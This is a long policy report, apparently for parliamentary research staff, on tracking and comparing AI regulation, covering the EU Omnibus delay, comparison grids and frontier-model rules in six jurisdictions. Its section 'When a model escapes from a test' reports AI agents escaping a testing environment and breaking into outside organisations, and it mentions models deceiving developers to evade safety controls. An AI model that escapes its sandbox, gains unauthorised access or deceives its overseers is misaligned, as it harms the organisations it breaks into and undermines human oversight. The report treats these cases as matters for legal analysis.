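Zurich's EU entry was the most misleading. In late August 2026, it had not been updated since 30 June 2025. It said the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products would apply from August 2027 and did not mention the Omnibus. It also gave the maximum fine as 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which was the ceiling in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The actual maximum is 7%. Zurich's Australia entry, however, was more up to date than the IAPP's. It was updated in March 2026 and included the national AI plan that the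 government had published on 2 December 2025, while the IAPP's January edition still described the plan as under development.

Staff should therefore check the date of each entry they use, since a tracker's overall reputation is a poor guide to how current its entry on any one country is. One event is also weak evidence for comparing trackers, and an EU law suits Digital Policy Alert particularly well. Its *Activity Tracker* covers the G20, EU members and Switzerland, so a service that wanted to follow Kenya would do better with the IAPP.

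### From proposal to correction

Once the European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, every briefing that gave 2 August 2026 needed a warning that the date might move, but it was too early to give a new one. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm CMS, explained that the high-risk duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available. *Digital Omnibus Package Series*, a summary by the law firm Covington, gave February 2027 as the proposed deadline for companies with generative AI already on the market to start marking its output as AI-made. Neither plan was kept, so a service that had copied them into its briefings would have had to correct itself twice.

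Covington had warned that the text would probably change. CMS called the proposal "the final Digital Omnibus on AI", so a hurried reader could have mistaken the proposal for the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also published a briefing at the proposal stage, and a legislature that used the briefing would have had to check it again in July.

Parliament and the Council adopted their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The May deal was the time to tell members that a delay was likely. But the old date remained the law until 27 July, so an adviser who told a committee in June that the EU had postponed the duties would have been too early.

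The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and late national regulators as the main reasons for the delay. Because of the Omnibus, at least five common statements about EU AI law are no longer true.

| Statement in an earlier briefing | Position from 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and policing apply from 2 August 2026 | They apply from 2 December 2027 |
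| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2027 | They apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Companies with generative AI already on the market must mark its output from 2 August 2026 | They have until 2 December 2026 |
| Companies must ensure that their staff know enough about AI | They must take measures to support staff in learning about it |
| High-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 escape the duties unless their design changes significantly | The cut-off moves to the new start dates |

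Staff who searched only for dates could miss the last two changes. The change to the cut-off may matter a lot, because systems put on the EU market before December 2027 or August 2028 will now escape the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. To find changes like these, staff need to compare the old and new texts line by line. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes this easy by marking additions in green and deletions in red. The law firm had it ready by 30 July, but staff should still check anything they quote against the Official Journal.

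Members could also make the opposite mistake of saying that the EU had paused its AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against that reading. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out that the Act's transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

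An alert from Digital Policy Alert would have caught the delay. These alerts are free and users can choose the subjects, according to Buza and Giardini (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The March edition of the same series, Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026), put the Parliament's and Council's positions on the Omnibus under content moderation, so someone who read only the AI regulation section would have missed them. It is safer to follow everything from a jurisdiction and to search for the EU's file number, 2025/0359, which stayed the same from the proposal to the final text.

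The correction itself can be short. Here is an invented one:

> Correction, 27 July 2026. Our briefing of 6 October 2025 said the EU's duties for high-risk AI would start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect today, amends Article 113 of the AI Act to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still starts on 2 August 2026. We checked the Official Journal this morning.

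It should go to everyone who received the original, and staff should add the same note to the top of the old briefing.

### Using AI to watch foreign law

Language models could do much of this monitoring, since they can read a gazette in any major language every morning and summarise what has changed. Few parliaments seem to use them for it. COSAC (2026), the conference of EU affairs committees from the EU's parliaments, surveyed its members early in the year. Eighteen parliaments or chambers used AI to draft or summarise documents, and 16 used it for research. Only two, the French Senate and Malta's parliament, used it to track EU legislation.

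The US Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Staff would use it to develop models that analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service and help organise the Library's collections. Newlen, who leads the Library, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that without it "we will be left behind, as will Congress". The sum is about 4% of the research service's annual budget. The Library based its case on legislative data in general, so better monitoring of foreign law would be at most a side benefit.

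The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, began testing AI tools systematically in spring 2024. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots that included chatbots for researching new topics, and reports that the quality of the output varied. TAB then wrote rules for its staff (TAB, 2025), which hold the person who uses an AI result fully responsible for it. AI may not be the only source for anything important, staff must check its output against other sources, and publications must disclose its use. People who know both the subject and the language must check translations. In a footnote to the English version of the guidelines, TAB discloses that staff used the translation program DeepL and then revised the result.

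In the COSAC survey, 26 of 33 respondents named accuracy or reliability as a main risk of AI tools, and 24 said the tools saved time in drafting or research. The survey didn't measure how often the tools were wrong. Spain's parliament mentioned invented content in summaries and the Italian Senate mentioned outdated information, two types of error that need different checks in work on foreign law.

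When a model cites an article of a law, a person should find that article in the official text, because the link may be wrong. In Zurich's entry on Hong Kong, a link labelled as the privacy ordinance leads to the copyright ordinance. Its address contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, but the mistake may not be ChatGPT's, since an editor could have pasted the wrong link. Anyone who clicked on it would have noticed the error.

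If a model gives a date, the researcher should check whether a later amendment changed it. A model trained on texts from before July 2026 that doesn't search the web will probably give the old date for the EU's high-risk duties. To find out whether a text is a proposal or a law, the researcher should look for the official publication number and then read the last few articles, where the start dates usually are. Summaries tend to drop exceptions and transitional rules, such as the one for systems already on the market, so somebody has to read those parts in full. In a translation, the researcher should check the verbs most carefully, because changing "may" to "must" adds a duty that isn't in the original.

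A change that a tool misses altogether is harder to notice, because there is no alert to check. The monthly visit to the official sources is the main protection. A service can also test a tool on a change the service already knows about, for example by giving the tool the Official Journal for July 2026 and seeing whether it reports the delay and the new cut-off for existing systems.

The OECD has designed a tool that makes some of these checks quicker. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes an interface that shows the AI's answer beside the source document, with the relevant passage highlighted, and limits each answer to one document. A researcher can check a claim in seconds, but the tool can't help with laws that nobody has added to its collection.

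TAB lets staff enter confidential material only into tools that comply with EU data protection law, do not keep the material for long and do not use it for training. Under similar rules, parliamentary staff could not paste other parliaments' replies to a comparative request into an ordinary public chatbot. For now, TAB also forbids AI tools that log in to password-protected services on a user's behalf. Under that rule, researchers would have to log in to the ECPRD website or the IAPP's members-only tracker themselves.

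## Choosing the questions on which to compare AI laws

The common labels "strict" and "light-touch" are a poor basis for a vote on AI rules because each can fit very different laws. Singapore has issued detailed but voluntary guidance on how companies should manage AI. Japan passed an AI statute in 2025 that lets the government request information and publicly name companies that don't comply, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses both countries to show that a rule's detail and its legal force are separate. Either country's approach could be called "light-touch", but a legislator can't learn from that label whether developers there must test their models.

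DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) report in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that the scholar Adam Thierer described both the Obama administration and the first Trump administration as taking a "light touch" with AI. Thierer was contrasting them with China and the EU, and the label may be fair for that comparison, but it doesn't show how the two administrations differed from each other.

A *comparison grid* is a table of dated answers to the same questions for every jurisdiction. It needs questions rather than headings, because entries under the same heading can cover different topics. Under the heading "Approaches", for example, contributors to Zurich's AI Policy Observatory describe risk categories for Brazil and a decision against AI-specific laws for Australia. Readers can't learn from either entry whether developers must report incidents.

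### Eleven dimensions, five laws

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) is an attempt to replace the labels with a taxonomy. The researchers name three problems:

- Governments and companies use "AI regulation" for anything from voluntary principles to laws with large fines. The UK's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" contained no binding requirements, so people may think the law protects them when it doesn't.
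- Countries regulate different things. Some write rules for a technology, such as generative AI, and others for its uses, such as hiring, which makes it hard to fit their rules together.
- The confusion discourages campaign groups and the public from taking part in lawmaking, which leaves industry more room to shape the result.

The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, and kept only dimensions that they could find in every document and measure without much discretion.

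| Dimension | What the researchers recorded | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the text has become law | Brazil's bill had passed only the Senate |
| Novelty | New law, or existing law adapted to AI | The US order relied on agencies' existing powers |
| Maturity of digital law | Other digital laws around it, such as data protection | The EU and China had the most, the US the least |
| Reach | Companies, government bodies or individuals | Canada's bill left out government bodies |
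| Enforcement | Reporting, outside audits, regulators, liability and supervised trials | The EU created an AI Office, while China used its existing internet regulator |
| Sanctions | Criminal charges, fines and orders to stop | Canada's bill created three new crimes |
| Operationalization | Technical standards, audits and expert staff | Three European standards bodies write the EU's standards |
| International cooperation | Fit with international principles | The EU shares the OECD's definition of AI |
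| Consultation | Role of companies and civil society | Of 253 stakeholders consulted on Canada's bill, 216 came from business |
| Regulatory approach | Duties before release, or remedies after harm | China scored high on both |
| Regulatory focus | The technology or its uses | The EU covers both |

They applied the taxonomy to the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, and Brazil's main AI bill. The jurisdictions grouped differently depending on the dimension, so a single scale from light to strict could not capture their differences. The United States and China, usually seen as opposites, both wrote rules for particular technologies. The EU, Canada and Brazil began with rules for uses of AI and added general-purpose AI later. China's enforcement was the most centralised, while the United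 States and Brazil divided enforcement among existing agencies.

The researchers also argue that regulation and innovation don't exclude each other, because China has both demanding rules and some of the world's leading AI companies. This does show that demanding rules don't make innovation impossible, but nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have done better without the rules.

The researchers had chosen all five texts for their binding requirements. By the time they published, President Trump had revoked the US order, Canada's bill had stalled and Brazil's had not become law, so only two of the five were in force. A reader who skipped the status row would have misunderstood the law in the US, Canada and Brazil.

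Some of the ratings are too coarse to use. The EU and Canada both got "high" for duties before release and "medium" for remedies afterwards, even though the EU has separate duties for general-purpose AI and the Canadian bill did not define it. That difference is probably the most important one for a committee working on frontier models. The researchers acknowledge that they struggled to rate consistently, and that information on budgets and consultation was hard to find and sometimes contradictory.

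The researchers also make a mistake in the EU's row on criminal charges, where they cite an annex that lists terrorism, human trafficking and other offences. These are the crimes for which police may, as an exception, use live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, and the annex creates no crimes for AI companies. A researcher who searches a long law for "criminal offences" can easily make this mistake, and can avoid it only by reading the article that refers to the list.

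### How the Congressional Research Service groups countries

In its June 2025 comparison for Congress, the Congressional Research Service calls the US and UK approaches "measured", the EU's approach broad, and China's AI laws targeted. "Broad" and "targeted" describe how much a law covers, but "measured" is closer to a compliment.

The service's way of sorting American proposals is more useful. It separates rules for the technology itself, rules for using AI across the economy, and rules for using it in one sector, such as finance. Biden's order belonged to the first group because it made developers report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A member can place almost any amendment in one of the three groups, and each group has a known weakness. Rules tied to a technical threshold, for instance, can go out of date quickly.

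The comparison deliberately leaves out chips, data centres and export controls. This keeps it to a manageable length, but a reader could underestimate how much the US government intervenes, because export controls on advanced chips affect who can train a frontier model. The country sections cover only the UK, the EU and China, and omit South Korea, which had enacted a comprehensive AI law five months earlier.

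The comparison covers state laws in a short box, which went out of date faster than the rest. California enacted a law on frontier developers in September 2025 and New York followed in December, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). "Measured" might still describe federal policy, but a company in San Francisco also has to obey California's law.

The service also reports that supporters of broad federal rules believe legal certainty and public trust would help innovation. Opponents believe that rules would slow American companies while China catches up. "Other analysts", whom the service does not name in the text, call this a false dichotomy and prefer a mix of targeted, flexible rules.

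One bill can both pay for researchers' computing time and require incident reports, so a legislature isn't choosing a point on a single scale between safety and growth. But some duties do have drawbacks. The service notes that Meta and Apple reportedly held back some AI products from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, though it adds that developers may find one EU law easier to follow than many different national ones. It makes sense to record public funding for AI separately from duties on developers, as Prabhakar and colleagues do in their framework, so that a generous research programme can't make up for weak safety rules in the comparison.

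### Starting from the problem

A grid based on one jurisdiction's law tends to make that jurisdiction look better than others. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They found that only the EU had binding rules in all four areas that applied to AI in general rather than to particular sectors. But they had based their definitions partly on the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that the result reflects "the framework's provenance, as much as the instrument's content".

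Comparative lawyers use the *functional method* to reduce this bias. The researcher starts with a practical problem, stated without legal terms, and looks for whatever deals with it in each legal system, regardless of name. Michaels (2006) explains in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* that institutions in different systems are comparable if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that they do a similar job. Lawyers have used this method to compare the English trust, in which one person holds property for another's benefit, with whatever does the same job in countries without trusts.

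For frontier models, the problem might be that a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researcher asks what would stop or delay the release, and works outwards:

1. Look for a duty or a power in the country's AI law, if it has one.
2. Look in general law, such as product safety, export control and emergency powers.
3. Look outside the law, for example at government testers who work by agreement with companies.
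4. For everything found, note who acts, on what authority, and what happens if the company refuses.

Under the Law Library's August 2023 rule, which counted only laws and bills that mention AI, a researcher would have stopped after step 1.

Some of the method's many critics object that its users look only at legal rules. Michaels replies that the method requires them to look at how rules work in practice and at responses outside the law, and that the fault lies with lawyers who don't. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a researcher with only three days will also be tempted to look only at the rules.

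Other critics object that the method ignores culture. Michaels answers that functionalists accept that law is part of a culture but describe it from the outside, which gives one useful view among several. Max-EuP 2012's *Comparative Law* reports that some scholars combine the functional and cultural approaches by studying how legal systems reach equivalent results in culturally specific ways.

Michaels's answer is hard to apply to China. Companies there must carry out a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public, which looks equivalent to the EU's duty to evaluate the riskiest models. But the Chinese rules also cover political content, and the Congressional Research Service cites an expert who connects them with the state's control of online news. If both duties go in the same row, it needs a note on which harms each addresses.

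A further objection, which Michaels attributes to the scholar De Coninck, is that functionalists presume that countries share a problem without proving it. The objection is a strong one for frontier AI, because most countries have no company that builds such models. Kenya can regulate how people there use a foreign model, but would find it much harder to control how an American company trains one. The grid should state at the top of each column whether the country has a frontier developer, so that members don't assume that a country without one is unconcerned about frontier AI.

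Michaels concludes that the method is strong for understanding and comparing laws but weak for deciding which law is better. That decision requires choosing a goal, which in a legislature is the members' job.

### Rules for filling in the grid

Prabhakar and colleagues score countries on 25 criteria, which is more than most research services could manage, but their rules for collecting evidence work with any number of criteria. Staff should fix the cutoff date and list the documents before looking for answers, so that nobody can add a favourable document later. They should also cite the article that supports each answer.

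A comparison should record a law's legal force separately from its detail. On the framework's five-point scale for force, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws get 5 and Singapore's guidance gets 2, however clear the guidance is. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were binding. Japan and Kenya had provisions in all four areas, but none were binding, so both countries would look thorough in a grid that recorded only whether a policy existed.

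A blank cell in a comparison table can mean either that no rule was found or that the answer isn't known. Prabhakar and colleagues mark a rule "absent" only if a defined search found nothing, and "not scorable" if the search couldn't settle the question. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after they had searched the official sources and an outside expert had reviewed the results. They found nothing within their scope in South Africa, which had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. Instead of leaving a cell blank, parliamentary staff can write "none found" or "don't know", with the date.

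Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet tested whether two people who use their framework reach the same answers. A research service can test its own grid in a day by having two researchers fill in the same column separately. Where they disagree, the question probably needs rewriting.

### Ten questions for frontier models

| Question | What counts as an answer | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which developers and models does the law cover? | The definition, any numerical threshold, and the position of foreign companies | Assuming that a company's headquarters decides |
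| 2. Which harms does it address? | Harms named in the text, such as weapons, loss of control or banned content | Assuming that "safety" means the same everywhere |
| 3. Does it cover models used only inside the company? | A provision on internal use, or a duty that starts before release | Assuming that a duty tied to sale or release covers them |
| 4. What must a developer do before release? | A specific task, when it is due, and who sees the result | Counting a duty to publish a safety policy as a duty to test |
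| 5. Must anyone outside the company test the model? | A tester with a legal right of access | Counting tests to which the company agreed voluntarily |
| 6. Which incidents must a developer report? | The definition, the recipient, the time limit, and whether near misses count | Counting a data-breach rule as covering every kind of AI incident |
| 7. Who can stop a model? | The official or court, the grounds, and what they can order | Treating a power to suspend a service as a power to recall a model |
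| 8. What is the penalty? | The maximum for breaking the duty in question | Quoting the highest fine anywhere in the law |
| 9. Who enforces the law? | The body, its powers, its staff and its budget | Assuming that a body named in the law is ready to act |
| 10. Has anyone enforced it? | A dated fine, order or investigation, or a reply from the enforcer | Treating silence as proof that companies comply |

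Question 1 is hard to answer from a law's threshold alone. Many laws on frontier models set their thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single calculations). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's frontier law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as many. The Congressional Research Service cites a May 2025 count in which numerous models had passed the lower figure and only one the higher. More have presumably passed both since then. A grid should therefore give the number of developers covered, if anyone has counted them, as well as the threshold.

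*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply according to where the users are, so a developer based in London or Tokyo may have to comply.

Question 3 is included because a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it. California requires large developers to publish a risk management framework that also covers internal use, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

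On questions 4 and 5, a law can get a "yes" while imposing only a weak duty. Of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, fewer than a third applied before release, and fewer than a quarter required anyone to share the result with a named authority. A "yes" for risk assessment may therefore refer to a document that no official sees. Almost all the evaluation bodies they found lacked the power to act on their own findings.

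For question 7, staff need to know how people get the model. A company can switch off a chatbot that it runs on its own computers, but no order to the company can recover copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Mistakes about penalties can be especially embarrassing. The EU's maximum fine of 7% of worldwide turnover applies to banned practices. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a legislator who quotes 7% in a debate on frontier models is giving more than double the correct percentage. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, so a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer to violate. It remains unclear what counts as a violation.

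### How the choice of questions picks the winner

The coding in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* contains enough for a small demonstration with three of its five texts.

| Question | EU AI Act | China's generative AI measures | Canada's bill | Looks strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high are the administrative fines? | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | Left to later regulations | EU |
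| Must companies generally submit a safety assessment to officials before public release? | No | Yes | No | China |
| Does the text create new crimes? | No | No, it refers to existing criminal law | Yes, three | Canada |

Depending on the question, an adviser could truthfully tell a committee that any of the three was the strictest. Adding a fourth question, whether the text ever became law, would exclude Canada from the comparison because its text never did.

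The choice of questions also affects comparisons between much more similar laws. California's and New York's frontier laws have nearly identical text, but New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times California's. New York would look much stricter in a comparison of penalties alone, but the two laws would look the same on most other questions.

Adding up the rows into a score doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide how much a fine counts relative to a criminal offence. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses unequal weights declare them before scoring and also publish the result with equal weights. For a committee, it is simpler to show the rows without a total.

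Staff should choose the questions before they read the laws. They can also ask the company and the campaign group that wrote to the member which questions each would add. The company will probably want the comparison grid to have a row on compliance costs, and the campaign group will probably want one on loss of control over AI. Including both makes it harder for either side to dismiss the grid as the other's work.

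## Comparing the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

The company and the campaign group disagree about whether other countries require testing before release. Staff can settle most of this dispute by answering the ten questions for six jurisdictions.

The grid below is split into two parts to fit the page. The United States has three columns because its main rules for frontier developers are state laws. The date in brackets shows when the newest text or report used for each answer was published. Before a member quotes the grid, staff should check whether the rules behind older answers have been amended, and compare the Chinese, Korean and Japanese columns with the original laws. "None found" means only that the research for this report found nothing.

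| Question | EU | US federal law | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to a frontier developer? | No, though France's Mistral is close (Dec 2026) | Yes (Dec 2026) | Yes, most of the American ones (Dec 2026) | No (Dec 2026) |
| Main law and status | AI Act, model duties applicable since 2 Aug 2025 (Jul 2026) | No frontier AI statute; the FRONTIER Act is a bill (Nov 2026) | SB 53, applicable since 1 Jan 2026 (Sep 2025) | RAISE Act, applicable from 1 Jan 2027 (Mar 2026) |
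| 1. Which developers and models? | General-purpose models offered in the EU; extra duties normally start above 10<sup>25</sup> operations (Jul 2026) | None found (Jun 2025) | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue (Sep 2025) | As in California (Mar 2026) |
| 2. Which harms? | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, threats to rights (Aug 2026) | None found (Jun 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Sep 2025) | Much as in California (Mar 2026) |
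| 3. Internal use? | Disputed (Oct 2026) | None found (Jun 2025) | Yes, with regular risk summaries to officials (Sep 2025) | Yes, in the developer's published framework (Mar 2026) |
| 4. What must happen before release? | Evaluation and risk reduction, but the Act sets no date for the tests (Jul 2026) | None found (Jun 2025) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model (Sep 2025) | Much as in California (Mar 2026) |
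| 5. Outside testing? | If the Commission demands access (Jul 2026) | By agreement only (Jun 2025) | No, but developers must disclose outside testers' role (Sep 2025) | No (Mar 2026) |
| 6. Which incidents? | Serious ones, "without undue delay" (Jul 2026) | No general AI duty found (Jun 2025) | Critical ones, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Sep 2025) | Within 72 hours (Mar 2026) |
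| 7. Who can stop a model? | The Commission (Aug 2026) | None found (Jun 2025) | SB 53 gives nobody this power (Sep 2025) | The RAISE Act gives nobody this power (Mar 2026) |
| 8. Maximum penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Jul 2026) | None specific to frontier AI (Jun 2025) | $1 million per violation (Sep 2025) | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats (Mar 2026) |
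| 9. Who enforces? | The Commission's AI Office (Aug 2026) | Existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (Jul 2026) | Attorney General (Sep 2025) | Attorney General, with a new state office (Mar 2026) |
| 10. Any enforcement? | Information requests since 24 Aug; no fine reported (Dec 2026) | Questions to seven chatbot companies under consumer law (Sep 2025) | None found; one public allegation (Feb 2026) | Too early (Dec 2026) |

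| Question | United Kingdom | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to a frontier developer? | Google DeepMind, which has an American parent (Dec 2026) | Several close competitors (Dec 2026) | No (Dec 2026) | No (Dec 2026) |
| Main law and status | No general AI statute (Sep 2026) | Generative AI measures, since 15 Aug 2023; labelling measures, since 1 Sep 2025 (Sep 2025) | AI Basic Act, since 22 Jan 2026 (Jan 2026) | AI promotion law, fully in force since 1 Sep 2025 (Sep 2025) |
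| 1. Which developers and models? | Anyone whom an existing law covers (Sep 2026) | Generative AI services for the public in China, of any size (Aug 2023) | AI businesses; special safety duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Jan 2026) | AI developers and users in general (Sep 2025) |
| 2. Which harms? | Those in each regulator's field (Sep 2026) | Banned political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright (Aug 2023) | Threats to life, safety and basic rights (Jan 2026) | Crime, data leaks and copyright breaches, among others (Sep 2025) |
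| 3. Internal use? | None found (Sep 2026) | No (Aug 2023) | Unclear; the risk duty covers a system's life cycle (Jan 2026) | No (Sep 2025) |
| 4. What must happen before release? | No general duty found (Sep 2026) | Security assessment and filing, if the service could sway public opinion (Aug 2023) | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry, with no fixed link to release (Jan 2026) | Nothing binding (Sep 2025) |
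| 5. Outside testing? | By agreement, with the AI Security Institute (Sep 2026) | Officials can test a service when it files (Mar 2024) | None found, though officials can investigate (Jan 2026) | By agreement only (Sep 2025) |
| 6. Which incidents? | Personal data breaches, within 72 hours (Sep 2026) | Major cyber incidents, usually within four hours (Nov 2025) | Cyber incidents, within 24 hours (Jan 2026) | Personal data breaches (Sep 2025) |
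| 7. Who can stop a model? | Nobody, for models as such (Sep 2026) | Regulators can suspend a service (Aug 2023) | The minister can order a company to end a violation (Jan 2026) | Nobody under this law (Sep 2025) |
| 8. Maximum penalty? | Varies; 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million under online safety law (Jan 2026) | Set by other laws (Aug 2023) | 30 million won, about $20,000 (Jan 2026) | None (Sep 2025) |
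| 9. Who enforces? | Ofcom, the data protection regulator and others (Sep 2026) | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies (Aug 2023) | Ministry of Science and ICT (Jan 2026) | The government can investigate and advise (Sep 2025) |
| 10. Any enforcement? | Ofcom opened a case about images made with Grok (Jan 2026) | Action against 3,500 AI products (Jun 2025) | No fines until at least Jan 2027 (Jan 2026) | Officials asked X to fix Grok (Jan 2026) |

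### Which companies have to comply

A hypothetical company has yearly revenue of $300 million and a model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If it offers the model in the EU, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company must evaluate it and report serious incidents. The same model falls below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. In China, the company would need to file if it offered the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, whatever the model's size or the computation used to train it.

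The EU can also adjust its computing threshold more easily than California can. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the Commission can put a model trained with less computing power in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. California's threshold is set in statute, so changing it requires a new statute.

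California's $1 million penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that has trained an enormous model but sold very little must still publish a basic report and tell the state about critical incidents, but it could ignore both duties without risking that fine.

### Testing before release

The EU's AI Act has most of what the member's amendment would require, in separate articles. *Article 55*, available as an unofficial copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is the Act's central provision on the riskiest models. It requires companies to evaluate each model and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It doesn't say that companies must finish this work before release. Article 53 requires them to keep their evaluation results and give them to the AI Office on request.

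A code of practice sets the timing for companies that sign its safety chapter. They promise to assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and to send the AI Office a report by then, with limited room for delay. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

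Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 of the Act are binding. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Advisers who call the EU's system "voluntary" have probably read about the code and missed Article 55. The opposite mistake is to quote a deadline from the code as though it were in the Act.

South Korea requires developers above its threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life cycle and to send the results to the science ministry. This requirement is close to the amendment's, although the law doesn't tie the work to the release date. The sanction is also weak, because the ministry can fine a company for disobeying an order to correct a violation, but not directly for skipping the risk assessment.

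In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain large models to test them before release, but the governor vetoed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. SB 53, which followed a year later, relies on the safety frameworks that large developers publish, and the state does not choose the tests or set a pass mark.

China does both, but mostly for a different purpose. In a 2024 technical document, its standards committee told companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of personal rights. A chatbot could pass with a high score without anyone having thoroughly tested whether it could help a competent chemist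 make a nerve agent.

### When a model escapes from a test

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such cases.

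The lawyers who doubt it point to the Act's exemption for research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's "development", which would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. The exemption is also harder to invoke if the company was already selling the model when the test went wrong. The grid lists the point as "disputed" because only a decision by the Commission, and probably a court case after that, will settle it.

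California's SB 53 clearly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having it stolen counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that breaks into three companies without hurting anyone.

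General laws can require faster reporting than AI-specific ones. China gives network operators four hours to report a major cyber incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. But this duty falls on the victim of the incident, and the developer of an AI model that broke into the network may have no duty to report. Legislators who want reports from developers therefore cannot rely on a cybersecurity law to provide them.

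### What the authorities have done so far

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but no one could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, examine models and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so the account is first-hand but comes from one side.

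In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but did not name the companies. A careful adviser would therefore tell a legislator that only the requests have been confirmed, and that the investigation of the two companies is still a press report.

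In September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission does have those powers, but "fully enforced" overstates the situation. The Commission had just begun to ask formal questions under the Act, and many of the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

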